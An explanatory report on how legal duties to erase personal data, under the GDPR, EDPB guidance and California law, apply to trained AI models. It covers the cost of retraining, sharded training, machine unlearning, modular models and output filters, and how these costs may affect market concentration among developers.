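# How data deletion obligations could shape competition and concentration among AI model developers

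## What deletion rules require of companies that train AI models

Data deletion obligations are legal duties to erase information a company holds. Most come from privacy statutes, and regulators and courts impose others case by case. For a developer (a company or institute that trains AI models rather than only using them), such a duty can extend beyond stored files to the models trained on them. Removing information from a trained model is far harder than removing it from a database, and an expense that is minor for a large developer may be more than a small one can afford. Deletion duties could therefore affect who can afford to train models, what data they use, and how many firms remain in the market. No study has yet measured that effect for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, so much of the evidence has to come from the text of the law,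 cost figures, economic theory and the record of earlier privacy rules.

### Why deleting a file leaves the model as it was

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters or weights, together with a fixed procedure for turning input into output with them. Training usually starts from random values. A program feeds the model a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the word that actually follows, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In its simplest form, one step looks like this:

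w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(w(t), x(t))

Here w(t) stands for the weights after t steps, x(t) for the text in that step, g for the gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest), and η for a small step size. The finished weights are the starting values minus the sum of all these shifts.

The sure way to rid a model of a document's influence is full retraining, which means training again from the start on a dataset without that document. Deleting the file alone leaves the weights unchanged, because the finished model no longer uses the file. Reversing the weight update that the document produced does not work either, because each later gradient depends on weights the document had already changed. If the document had been left out at step 1,000, every step from 1,001 onwards would have gone a little differently.

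*Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of erasure and rectification in machine learning, stresses that a model is not equivalent to its training data. A model may retain nothing of one record and reproduce another word for word. It can also produce statements about a person that were not in any training document. A developer therefore cannot find out what its model holds about someone by searching the dataset.

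### Who can demand a deletion

The most common demand is the erasure request, in which a person legally requires a company to delete personal data about them. In the European Union, it rests on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied since 2018. The person addresses the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The controller must erase the data without undue delay if one of several grounds applies, for instance if the person has withdrawn consent or successfully objected to the processing, or if the processing was unlawful from the beginning. Exceptions include freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims. Article 12 gives the controller one month to respond, and two more if requests are complex or numerous. A large training run can take weeks or months, so a developer could hardly train a new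 model for each request, even with unlimited money.

An erasure request clearly applies to stored data. Whether it also applies to a model depends on whether the model contains personal data, and even then lawyers disagree about what the developer must do. As Grasshoff and colleagues explain, Article 19 also requires a controller to notify the parties with whom it has shared the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But models pass from firm to firm, and each firm may adapt what it receives, so a developer often doesn't know how many versions of its model exist.

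A regulator can issue a corrective order under Article 58 of the GDPR once it has found an infringement. Velli (2025), in *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, points out that the regulator can order erasure on its own initiative, without a request from the person affected. Corrective orders have the broadest reach of the deletion instruments because they can cover single records, a whole dataset, or the model. An order from a regulator or court to destroy a trained model because of the data behind it is called a model deletion order, or algorithmic disgorgement. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has obtained several.

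The remaining route is a private lawsuit. Article 79 of the GDPR lets a person take a data controller to court, where a judge can enforce the right to erasure. Under the US Copyright Act, a court may order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them, and some rights holders have asked courts to order the destruction of trained models on the same basis. Depending on the claim, a judge can act against the copied files, the model, or only the model's outputs, in the last case through an injunction against displaying certain material.

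### What European regulators can order

*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), gives the fullest official account of the regulators' powers. The EDPB, which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted the opinion on 17 December 2024. The Irish authority had requested it in September, noting that the national authorities had no common position. The opinion guides authorities in individual cases and does not set a rule for every model.

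Everything begins with the question whether the model is anonymous, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. The EDPB declined to treat all models as anonymous merely because they consist of numbers. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, in its word, and someone may be able to get it out again. For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must both be insignificant:

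- the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model;
- the likelihood that such data comes out in response to queries, whether or not the user was looking for it.

The test covers "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. Authorities should consider the nature of the training data, who has access to the model, what additional information an attacker could obtain and at what cost, and the state of technology. The likelihoods must be insignificant for *any* person in the data. Read strictly, this means a model fails if one private telephone number can be extracted from it, no matter how little it retains about everyone else. Some models fail by design, such as one tuned on recordings of a person to mimic their voice.

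The EDPB expected that authorities might reach different conclusions about a public model, open to an unknown number of people using unknown methods, and a model that only employees can use. It also noted that measures applied to outputs may do nothing to prevent direct extraction from the model. Both points are a problem for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. These developers cannot limit who attacks the weights, and an output filter (software that blocks certain information from being shown but leaves the model unchanged) is of little use once the weights are on somebody else's computer.

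A developer that claims its model is anonymous bears the burden of proving it. Authorities should look for records of how the developer chose its sources, what it filtered out and which attacks it tested. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists that particular attack. If the records do not allow an authority to confirm the claim, the authority may conclude that the developer has breached its duty of accountability. Much of this paperwork is the same regardless of how many users a model has.

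The EDPB listed measures, in order of rising severity, that an authority can take when it finds that a developer trained a model unlawfully. The authority can issue a fine or temporarily limit the processing. It can order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset or, where that is not possible, the whole dataset, the model, or both. Every measure has to be appropriate, necessary and proportionate. Authorities may weigh the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of personal data and the "technical and financial feasibility" of the measure. They may also consider what the developer could do instead, and the board gives retraining as an example.

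Erasing a model is therefore a possible sanction, but far from the default. The feasibility test could also reduce the effect on competition, because a remedy that a large developer can afford may be disproportionate for a small one. This is an inference, since the board did not weight its factors or say how much an authority should consider a company's size.

The consequences can also reach companies that did not train the model. If a firm builds a product on another developer's model that still contains unlawfully processed data, the EDPB would have authorities ask whether the firm appropriately checked the model's origins, including whether a regulator or court had already found an infringement. If the original developer made the model anonymous before the firm deployed it, the earlier breach should not affect the later use. This gives developers a reason to invest in anonymisation, provided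 they can prove the model is anonymous.

### Whether one person can demand a retrained model

The opinion's corrective measures are for developers that have infringed the GDPR, but an ordinary erasure request may concern data that a developer used lawfully. Grasshoff and colleagues report disagreement over whether such a request can require retraining. Juliussen and colleagues, legal scholars whom the survey quotes, argue that a request for full retraining has a legal basis in Article 17 and that the controller should carry it out, because no other method has a proven guarantee of removal. The French data protection authority, CNIL, concluded that because retraining costs so much, "the request for erasure may in principle be rejected."

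The two positions differ on whether cost can limit the right itself or only the choice of method. If Juliussen and colleagues are correct, a single successful request could cost a company as much as the original training run. On CNIL's reading, the right still exists, but what it achieves in practice depends on what cheaper techniques can do. The obvious candidate is machine unlearning, a group of methods that try to remove the influence of chosen data without full retraining, but Grasshoff and colleagues found no standard way to verify its results. They see output filters as an emergency measure at most, because the data stays in the model and users have found ways around the filters.

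Before complying, a developer also has to establish what its model holds about the person who made the request. CNIL accepts that this does not generally seem possible today, so a controller may be able to decline a request by showing that it cannot identify the person in its model. Grasshoff and colleagues call this a potential loophole. If read broadly enough, it would remove most of the right's force against models and most of the cost to developers.

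### California's rule

California has settled by statute part of what the EDPB left to case-by-case assessment. Assembly Bill 1008, in effect since 1 January 2025, amended the definition of personal information in the California Consumer Privacy Act to state that such information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". A developer can no longer answer a Californian's request by arguing that models, by their nature, cannot hold personal information.

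The Act's right to delete is narrower than the European one. It covers information that a business collected *from* the consumer, which suggests first-party data, meaning data a company collects from users of its own services. The Act also excludes much publicly available information from its definition of personal information. A developer that trains on its customers' conversations is therefore more exposed to deletion requests than one that trains only on public web pages. Small firms may be exempt, because the Act applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $27 million or buying, selling or sharing data on 100,000 consumers or households. A business has 45 days to respond to a request and can extend that once by another 45. Consumers cannot sue over a refused deletion; the state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the right.

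The amendment does not specify how to delete information from a model or mention retraining. Its definition depends on what a system can output. A developer might therefore argue that a reliable filter takes the system outside the definition, which would make the Californian duty much cheaper to satisfy than one that applied to the weights. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that argument.

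### What developers do in practice

Companies usually follow the least expensive reading of these rules. *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, written for privacy professionals in June 2026 by Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, describes this practice. The privacy team deletes the source data wherever the company stores it and keeps the requester's data out of later training runs, fine-tuning jobs (smaller rounds of training that adapt an existing model) and feedback loops. Models that have already learned from the data stay in use without being retrained. This report calls the practice exclusion from future training.

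Kota argues that a company can guarantee exclusion and let an auditor check it, whereas unlearning is not yet reliable enough to support a claim of compliance. Kota also argues that one person's influence is spread so thinly over billions of parameters that retraining would hardly improve that person's privacy. These arguments apply only if the training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests already show that the model is not memorising or leaking data. If any of these conditions fails, Kota says a "planned refresh is back on the table".

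Kota works for a company that would have to pay for the alternative, and concedes that the position "has not been tested in enforcement". The dilution argument is also weaker than it sounds, because it describes the average person in the dataset, while the EDPB's test for anonymity covers each person, including anyone whose address the model has memorised. Whether a model passes then depends on the quality of the leakage tests, which Grasshoff and colleagues describe as unreliable.

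The laboratories' notices to users fit this account fairly well. When Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025, it told users that switching off the training setting would keep their stored chats out of future training runs, but not out of models already trained or runs already under way. OpenAI's 2024 privacy policy said that if the company could not correct a false statement about a person in ChatGPT's answers, the person could ask it to remove their information from the outputs. This promise did not extend to the model's weights. Neither notice committed the company to retraining a model at an individual's request.

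For now, a developer handling an ordinary erasure request needs some staff time, a search of its storage and an up-to-date list of people to leave out of future training. It would face large costs only if an authority or a court rejected this practice or found that the original training was unlawful.

### The Digital Omnibus

A pending change to the GDPR would make that second event less likely in Europe. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The proposal included a new article naming "legitimate interest" as a basis for developing and operating AI. Legitimate interest is one of the legal grounds on which a company may process personal data without consent. To rely on it, a company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, need the data to pursue that interest, and show that the rights of the people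 concerned do not outweigh it.

The member states at first resisted the new article, and a compromise text of 15 April 2026 explicitly opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. They later changed course, and on 21 October 2026 the Council, in which the national governments sit, announced an agreed position in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new Article 88bis in the agreed text would allow companies to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest when they develop or operate an AI system or model. Many developers already rely on that ground, but its use for training has been legally contested. Cornelißen reads the text as keeping the balancing test, and the text confirms the right to object under Article 21.

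Sensitive data, such as health information, would get a narrower exception, covering only data in the training set that the developer did not set out to collect. A developer that found such data would have to delete it or, if that were not technically possible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

The effect on deletion duties would be mixed. The EDPB's harsher measures become available when training was unlawful, so a firmer legal basis for training would leave fewer occasions for them. Individual erasure requests would continue, because the right to object would remain and a successful objection is a ground for erasure under Article 17. The rule on sensitive data would also add output filters to the GDPR as an acceptable fallback. How often developers could use that fallback depends on how "technically possible" is interpreted, since a developer that still has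 its dataset is always technically able to retrain and the obstacle is cost.

The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the safeguards do little. It says that the right to object would apply even if the new article did not mention it, and that the text in effect presumes that the company's interest prevails. There is also disagreement about who would gain most from the change.

None of this is law. The text is the Council's position for talks with the Parliament and the Commission, which can begin only when the Parliament has adopted its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Shortly before the Council's agreement, the camps in the Parliament were still far apart (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the Parliament's position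 in February 2027. Rudl adds that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council text, and that the Council wants the Commission to report on whether the requirements are proportionate for small and medium-sized firms. Running coverage at netzpolitik.org (*Digitaler Omnibus*) showed no further formal step up to 20 November 2026.

### Fixed cost and concentration

Whether any of these duties changes the market depends less on its total cost than on how that cost varies with a developer's size. Retraining a given model is a fixed cost, meaning that it does not grow with the number of customers or requests.

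Suppose four developers share a market of 100 million customers, and each earns $5 a year per customer after all expenses except deletion. A new rule then requires every developer, whatever its size, to spend $60 million a year on deletion.

| Developer | Customers | Deletion cost per customer | Left from the $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 million | $1.50 | $3.50 |
| B | 30 million | $2.00 | $3.00 |
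| C | 20 million | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| D | 10 million | $6.00 | −$1.00 |

Developer D now loses money on every customer and leaves the market unless it can raise its price. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in per cent. It ranges from near zero in a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 under a monopoly. Before the rule, the index is 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000. If D's customers move to the other three developers in proportion to their size, the shares become about 44, 33 and 22 per cent, and the index rises to about 3,580.

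If the industry instead spent the same $240 million as a charge of $2.40 per customer, every developer would keep $2.60 per customer, D would stay in the market, and the index would not change. Handling erasure requests one at a time is closer to this second case, because a developer with more users will usually receive more requests. Full retraining is closer to the first case, though the example overstates the advantage of large developers by charging everyone the same amount, when a developer with a bigger model pays more to retrain it.

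## What it costs to remove data from a trained model

The $60 million deletion bill in the example above was made up, and the real cost depends on the method. Retraining a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, quickly adjusting its weights can cost a few dollars in computing time, and blocking a name in the output costs even less. The cheaper methods provide weaker guarantees that the data is gone, so the cost largely depends on whether the law requires a model free of the data or only requires deleting the source files.

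*AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) sorts removal methods by how strongly they guarantee that the deleted data has no effect on the model. Full retraining and methods that split up the training data give a deterministic guarantee, which lets a developer state that the data had no effect at all. Machine unlearning gives at best a probabilistic guarantee, which lets a developer state only that any remaining effect is very likely close to zero.

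### Full retraining

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) judges all other methods against full retraining. Two training runs on identical data end with different weights, because chance affects the starting values and the order of the data. The paper therefore counts a record as removed if the method produces models with the same probability distribution as models trained without the record. Full retraining meets this definition unless the developer misses a copy in the training data, such as a quotation of the deleted page on another site.

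Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, price a run with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Operations are the arithmetic steps in a training run. A chip's peak speed is the maximum number of operations it can perform per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. The Nvidia H800's peak speed is about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so a run of 10²⁵ operations at 25% utilisation takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu consider utilisation of 15–35% and prices of $1.50–$3.00 per chip-hour plausible for the main stage of training. The same run would cost about $12 million at the highest utilisation and lowest price in those ranges, and about $56 million at the lowest utilisation and highest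 price.

Developers use most of their research computing before the final training run, on small-scale experiments, synthetic data generation, and full models they never release. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated the split for three developers, including two Chinese firms that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Developer | Period | Research computing | Share for final runs | Final runs |
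|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $500 million |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The last column covers all the models a company released from that spending, so repeating a single run costs less than the amount shown. Much of MiniMax's high share comes from one family of video models. Without that family, the share would be 12% or somewhat more. The error margins are wide for all three.

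A repeat run skips most of the remaining spending, because the developer already knows which architecture, data mixture and settings work. Denain and Wu make the same point about competitors, who could copy a model for a fraction of its original cost if they learned what had worked. Staff costs should also fall, because a repeat run needs engineers to supervise it but few researchers to design it. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts research staff at 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. The estimates leave out the lost use of the chips, which cannot train the next model or serve customers while they repeat an old run.

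The cost of training runs has risen since 2024. The most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. That is roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, or about a doubling every year. Cottier and colleagues had earlier measured growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016 and projected runs above $1 billion by 2027. The database lacks cost estimates for many models, so it may be missing more expensive runs. Company totals are larger but are a poor guide to the cost of a single run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which covers all its uses of computing.

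The developer also has to repeat everything that came after pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, which produces a model that continues text. Fine-tuning on example conversations turns that model into an assistant, and in reinforcement learning a program scores the model's attempts at a task and shifts the weights towards the better ones. Both stages start from the pre-trained weights, so their results are useless once those weights change. Denain and Wu include both stages in the final training run, but not new safety tests or new versions of any compressed or specialised models that the developer derived from the old model.

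Retraining can also cause problems for customers. Achille and colleagues point out that a retrained model can behave quite differently from its predecessor, even with the same data, and that small differences are enough to disrupt software built around the model. They argue that frequent retraining would make most large systems "essentially unusable".

Checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) can shorten retraining. The developer goes back to the last checkpoint before the deleted record first appeared and continues from there without the record. If the run passes through the data once, in random order, a single deletion means repeating half the run on average. With k deletions, the developer has to go back to before the earliest deleted record, so the expected share to repeat is k/(k + 1), or 90% for nine deletions. Checkpoints therefore help mainly when the developer can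 guess which data people will want deleted and train on it last.

### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed organising training from the outset so that each record can influence only a small part of the system. They called the method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. The developer divides the data at random into S equal shards, with each record in only one of them.
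2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and these models exchange no information.
3. Within a shard, it adds the data in slices and saves the weights before each new slice.
4. To answer a query, it runs all S models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.

To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model for that record's shard, starting from the weights saved before training on the slice that contains the record. Slicing reduces the work on a shard by at most a third on average, so most of the reduction comes from sharding. This guarantees deletion as strongly as full retraining does, because no other model was trained on the record.

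Suppose k requests arrive, each for one record, and fall on the shards at random. One request misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S. All k requests miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^k. The shard therefore needs retraining with probability 1 − (1 − 1/S)^k, and since this holds for every shard, the expected share of shards to retrain is the same:

share = 1 − (1 − 1/S)^k

| Requests in one batch (S = 20) | Expected share of a full run |
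|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

The saving disappears as requests accumulate. Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit at about three requests per shard. With 20 shards, that is 60 requests, which would require retraining about 95% of the shards. Handling requests one at a time is worse, since 50 separate retrainings at 5% each equal two and a half full runs. A developer would therefore collect requests for as long as the legal deadline allows. It could also use more shards, but the share to retrain is close to 1 − e^(−k/S) for k requests and S shards, so keeping it below half requires about 1.4 shards for every request.

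Bourtoule and colleagues considered the limit generous, because the requests Google receives under the right to be forgotten amount to roughly one in a million records. But at that rate, a training set of a billion web documents would draw 1,000 requests, enough to hit all 20 shards many times over. A single person can also appear in many documents. If 50 pages mention someone and the pages lie in random shards, one erasure request requires the same 92% retraining as 50 requests from different people. A developer can avoid this with its own users' data by keeping each account's data in one shard, but text from the open web isn't labeled by person.

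Splitting the data also reduces accuracy, because each model learns from less of it. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues made deletion 4.63 times faster on a set of shopping records (8 requests) and 2.45 times faster on images of house numbers (18 requests), and lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a harder task with 1,000 kinds of object, deletion was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and the share of images with the right label among the model's top five answers fell by 19 points. On another task, with 10 shards, starting from a model already trained on public images reduced the loss to about 4 points, counting only the model's top answer. The deletion guarantee then covers only the data added afterwards, not the public images.

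All these experiments used image classifiers or small networks. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions SISA only as an inspiration for future work on language models. Running costs would also be an obstacle, since every query has to pass through all the models.

### Requests that are not random

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently of each other and of the model. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, October 2026) drops both assumptions. Requesters act collectively if they choose what to delete with knowledge of the whole dataset, as a guild of novelists might if its members voted on a joint withdrawal. They act adaptively if they decide what to delete next after seeing how earlier deletions changed the model.

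A small theoretical example shows how coordination can increase the damage from deletion requests. A dataset contains two groups of records, equally important and about equally large, and the requesters may delete half of the records. The model gets worse only when a group disappears completely. By chance, one group may be slightly smaller than half and the other slightly larger. Coordinated requesters know the sizes and delete the smaller group, while uncoordinated requesters have to guess. The expected error rises by 3/16 with coordination and by 1/8 without it, so coordinated requesters do 1.5 times the damage.

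Cianfarani and Cohen trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and deleted 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000, retraining fully each time. Accuracy started at roughly 88%. Deleting pictures at random left it at 83.2%. Deleting the most valuable pictures first, in an order fixed at the start, left it at 81.6%. When the people requesting deletion recalculated after every batch which remaining pictures were most valuable, accuracy fell to 62.7%.

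Full retraining is the most thorough removal method, but it gave no protection here because the damage came from losing the data. A developer facing an organised withdrawal would have to pay for replacement data as well as computing. But the experiment is an extreme case. The requesters controlled 36% of the dataset, knew all of it and wanted to do harm, and the developer was not allowed to add new data. The test also covered only one small model. SCRUB, an approximate unlearning method, lost very little accuracy under the same requests, perhaps only because it removed less.

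Coordination also changes how much retraining is needed when a model is trained in shards. Twenty random deletion requests affect 64% of 20 shards on average, but twenty people who knew where their records were could affect every shard. If the developer has put all the guild's novels in one shard, however, a joint withdrawal requires retraining equal to only 5% of a full run.

According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA's deletion guarantee is proven only for requests that do not depend on the published models. A model's answers can reveal something about which records share a shard, and if people choose their deletions on that basis, the surviving models may still carry a trace of the deleted data. The paper proposes drawing the shards independently of one another and adding noise to hide individual records. A record can then be in several shards, so deleting it may require retraining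 several models.

### Approximate unlearning

Machine unlearning in the narrower sense starts from the finished model and changes its weights a little. The developer collects the data to remove and a sample of the data to keep, and then trains briefly to minimise

−E(removed data) + λ · E(kept data)

where E is the model's prediction error and λ sets the balance between the two goals. The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so the error on the removed data grows while the second term keeps the rest of the model working. Other methods train on random answers in place of the true ones, or push the model's internal signals away from their usual values.

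Fine-tuning a model to remove data can cost far less than retraining it. *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Eldan and Russinovich tried to remove the Harry Potter books from a model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced expressions typical of the books with neutral ones and fine-tuned the model on the result. This took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for the original training. At $2 per GPU-hour, the fine-tuning would cost about $2 and the original training $368,000.

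It is harder to establish how well the removal worked. Mathematicians can bound how much of a record's influence remains in a simple statistical model, but not in a large neural network, so developers of large networks have to rely on tests, and a naive test can mislead. Achille and colleagues give the example of a model that tells cats from dogs. If it had never been trained on a particular photo of a dog, it would still call the animal a dog. A model that gets the photo wrong after the deletion is therefore not in the state it would have been in without that photo, and the unusual mistake may even draw attention to the deleted record.

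### Whether unlearning removes information or hides it

Most tests from 2025 and 2026 find that the standard methods for removing data from a trained model hide the information rather than remove it. One way to test a method is to train the model a little more afterward and see whether the information comes back. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied six methods to Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. All six lowered the model's accuracy on the data to be removed, which started at 78.9%. For two of the methods, one round of fine-tuning on the removed data then brought accuracy back to about 77%. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also restored information, but more slowly.

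Anyone can put information back into a model by training on it, so recovery after extra training does not by itself show that the model retained anything. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore adds a control in which the tester gives the same extra training to a model that never had the data. There is evidence that something remained only if the unlearned model recovers the information systematically faster than the control model learns it.

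Compressing a model can test whether unlearning worked without using any of the deleted data. To make models cheaper to run, developers often round each weight to one of a few allowed values, a step called quantisation. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 2.31 to 2.33. Both round to 2.3, so quantisation erases the change. *QUAIL* (2026) gives a general rule that a change must exceed about half the distance between allowed values to survive, and reports that rounding to 4 bits can restore 80% or more of the supposedly removed knowledge. A developer could therefore undo its own deletion through routine compression to save money.

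In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained small decoders to read answers from the intermediate layers of unlearned models, and tested them on questions held out of the decoders' training. In one case, the removed fact was that a party took place in 2005. After unlearning, the model answered 2004, but a decoder attached three layers before the end still produced 2005. The paper also proves that the last layer can become insensitive to a piece of information while the layers below keep it in full. Someone who can only query a model cannot use such a decoder, but an employee or anyone who has downloaded the weights can.

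Newer methods are better at keeping removed information from returning. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a model against their own decoders. After an attempt to retrain the information, it reproduced 61% less of the removed news text word for word than a model treated with an earlier method designed to resist such attempts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that most methods change the strongest patterns in the model's internal signals, which further training easily restores, so its own method targets the weaker ones. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, *RepSelect* (2026) resisted both compression and retraining on harmless text, with the probability of the removed answers rising by at most 0.1 points. Retraining on text close to the removed material was more effective at recovering it. After 4-bit compression, the score for remembered facts in *Fast Unlearning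 at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) fell further on a set of books but rose from about 19 to 29 on a set of news articles.

The inventors of each method tested it against attacks they already knew, on models far smaller than those at the frontier. A developer could reasonably claim that such a method makes the removed data harder to recover, but could not yet give a regulator the kind of assurance that retraining provides.

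Repeated deletions add to the cost. Xu and colleagues ran sequences of up to 100 deletion requests and found that some settings ruined the model's performance on everything, and that further training could not repair the damage. *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes how a hostile user could exploit this by sending many requests in quick succession. Each deletion may cost only a few dollars, but the damage builds up until the developer has to go back to an earlier copy of the model or retrain.

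### Modular models

A developer that knows in advance which datasets it may have to give up can keep each one in a separate part of the model. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a language model this way in *FlexOlmo*. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer contains several parallel blocks (the experts) and a router sends each piece of text through a few of them.

The developer first trains a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of general web text. The owner of a separate dataset then copies the public model's blocks and trains only the copy, using 50 billion tokens of its own data. Because every owner trains against the same frozen public model, the finished blocks work together without joint training. To remove a dataset, the developer deletes the block trained on it and the matching entry in the router. This takes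 no computing and is certain to remove the data's influence, because the data never affected any other part of the model.

Shi and colleagues tested this by removing the block they had trained on news. The model became worse at writing news, but its results on unrelated tasks hardly changed. Training the public model had taken 512 H100 chips three days, or about 37,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $74,000 at $2 an hour. That is tiny by commercial standards, and nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier model.

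This convenience lowers the model's quality and raises the developer's running costs. In a version with four datasets, the modular model averaged 47.8 points across 24 tasks. A model trained jointly on the same data scored 51.5 with about twice the computing, and 46.3 with equal computing. The full version of FlexOlmo also uses 20 billion parameters for each token, compared with 7 billion in the public model, so every answer is more expensive. *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), published by Ai2, the institute behind FlexOlmo, describes a Danish project that replaced most blocks with much smaller add-ons. The project's best version beat a model with full-size blocks while using less than a third of the parameters.

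Modular removal works well when a publisher withdraws an archive or a licence expires, but it does little for an individual. If one person's data is in the news block, the developer has to drop or retrain the whole block. When requests are spread over many blocks, the shard formula applies again. Data in the public part stays in the model whichever blocks are removed. The guarantee would also lapse if the developer fine-tuned all the parts together after merging them, because information from one block could then pass into the rest. Ai2 is working on separate fine-tuning for each new skill, which might avoid this problem. In another of its projects, the blocks' specialities emerge during training, which probably makes them less useful for deletion because a block would no longer correspond to a known dataset.

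Existing models can be converted, but the result is weaker. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) presents a way to move selected knowledge into new blocks of a finished mixture-of-experts model and then remove those blocks. Some of the knowledge stayed behind, and the best results required light approximate unlearning afterwards. The combination performed about as well as the strongest unlearning methods, so it is subject to the same uncertainty.

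### Output filters

Filters do not change a model's weights. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, distinguishes filters that act on the input, the model's internal signals, and the output. An input filter can block questions that mention a protected name. A filter on the internal signals can shift them while the model computes an answer. An output filter can lower the probability of certain words, or scan the finished text and replace it with a refusal.

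A developer can set up such a filter within hours, without any model training. The filter guarantees only that the service will not display what it recognises, so a misspelt name, a translation or a description that avoids the name may get through. A stricter filter catches more of these, but also blocks harmless answers about other people with the same name. To block a name, the developer has to keep it on a list, which is hard to reconcile with a request to delete it.

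Hutson and colleagues recommend combining thorough removal for legally significant requests with filters for everyday safety. Thorough removal by retraining has a fixed cost, whereas a filter costs almost nothing to install but has to run on every query, so its cost grows with the number of users.

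## How the cost falls on large and small developers

In the invented market with four developers, everyone paid the same amount for deletion. Real deletion duties mix fixed and variable costs, and a simple formula combines them:

b = (K + m·q + r·F) / R

- K is the fixed cost of compliance. It pays for lawyers, a system for receiving requests, and records of where the training data came from, even in a year without a single request.
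- m is the cost of handling one request, such as checking who sent it, searching the stored data and adding the person to an exclusion list.
- q is the number of requests in a year.
- r is the number of extra training runs that the law forces in a year. A run that the developer had planned anyway does not count.
- F is the cost of one such run.
- R is the developer's yearly revenue.

The burden b is the share of revenue that a developer spends on complying with deletion obligations, so b = 0.05 means five cents of every dollar it earns.

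### When size is an advantage

The fixed cost of compliance, K, always takes up a smaller share of revenue, R, as revenue grows, so large developers have the advantage if K makes up most of the total cost.

The effect of retraining is less clear, because the cost of a run, F, also grows with the developer's size. If F is proportional to R^α, the retraining part of the burden, r·F/R, is proportional to R^(α−1). With α = 1, the cost of a run rises in proportion to revenue, so this burden is the same for large and small developers. With α = 0.5, a developer with 100 times the revenue pays only 10 times as much for a run, so its burden is a tenth as heavy. If α is above 1, the larger developer has the heavier burden.

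Forced retraining can take a larger share of revenue from a large developer than from a small one. The share depends on how expensive the model is relative to sales, and developers often train a model long before they have customers for it. For example, a company that earns $200 million a year and has just spent $300 million on a model meant to compete with the best would spend 150% of its annual revenue on one retraining. A company that earns $20 million a year from a specialised model that cost $1 million to train would spend 5%.

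The number of requests also need not grow in proportion to revenue. Two developers that train on the same copy of the public web hold data on the same people, even if one has a thousand times as many customers. If 10,000 of those people send deletion requests to both developers, and each request costs $100 to handle, each developer pays $1 million. That is 10% of revenue for a developer earning $10 million and 0.02% for one earning $5 billion.

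However, well-known companies probably receive far more requests, because few people will write to a developer they have never heard of. Google alone received 3.2 million deletion requests between 2014 and 2019, according to figures cited in *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding et al., 2026). California's right to delete covers information collected from the consumer, which ties requests even more closely to the number of users. A consumer service with many free users could therefore have a higher m·q/R than a smaller firm that sells to businesses.

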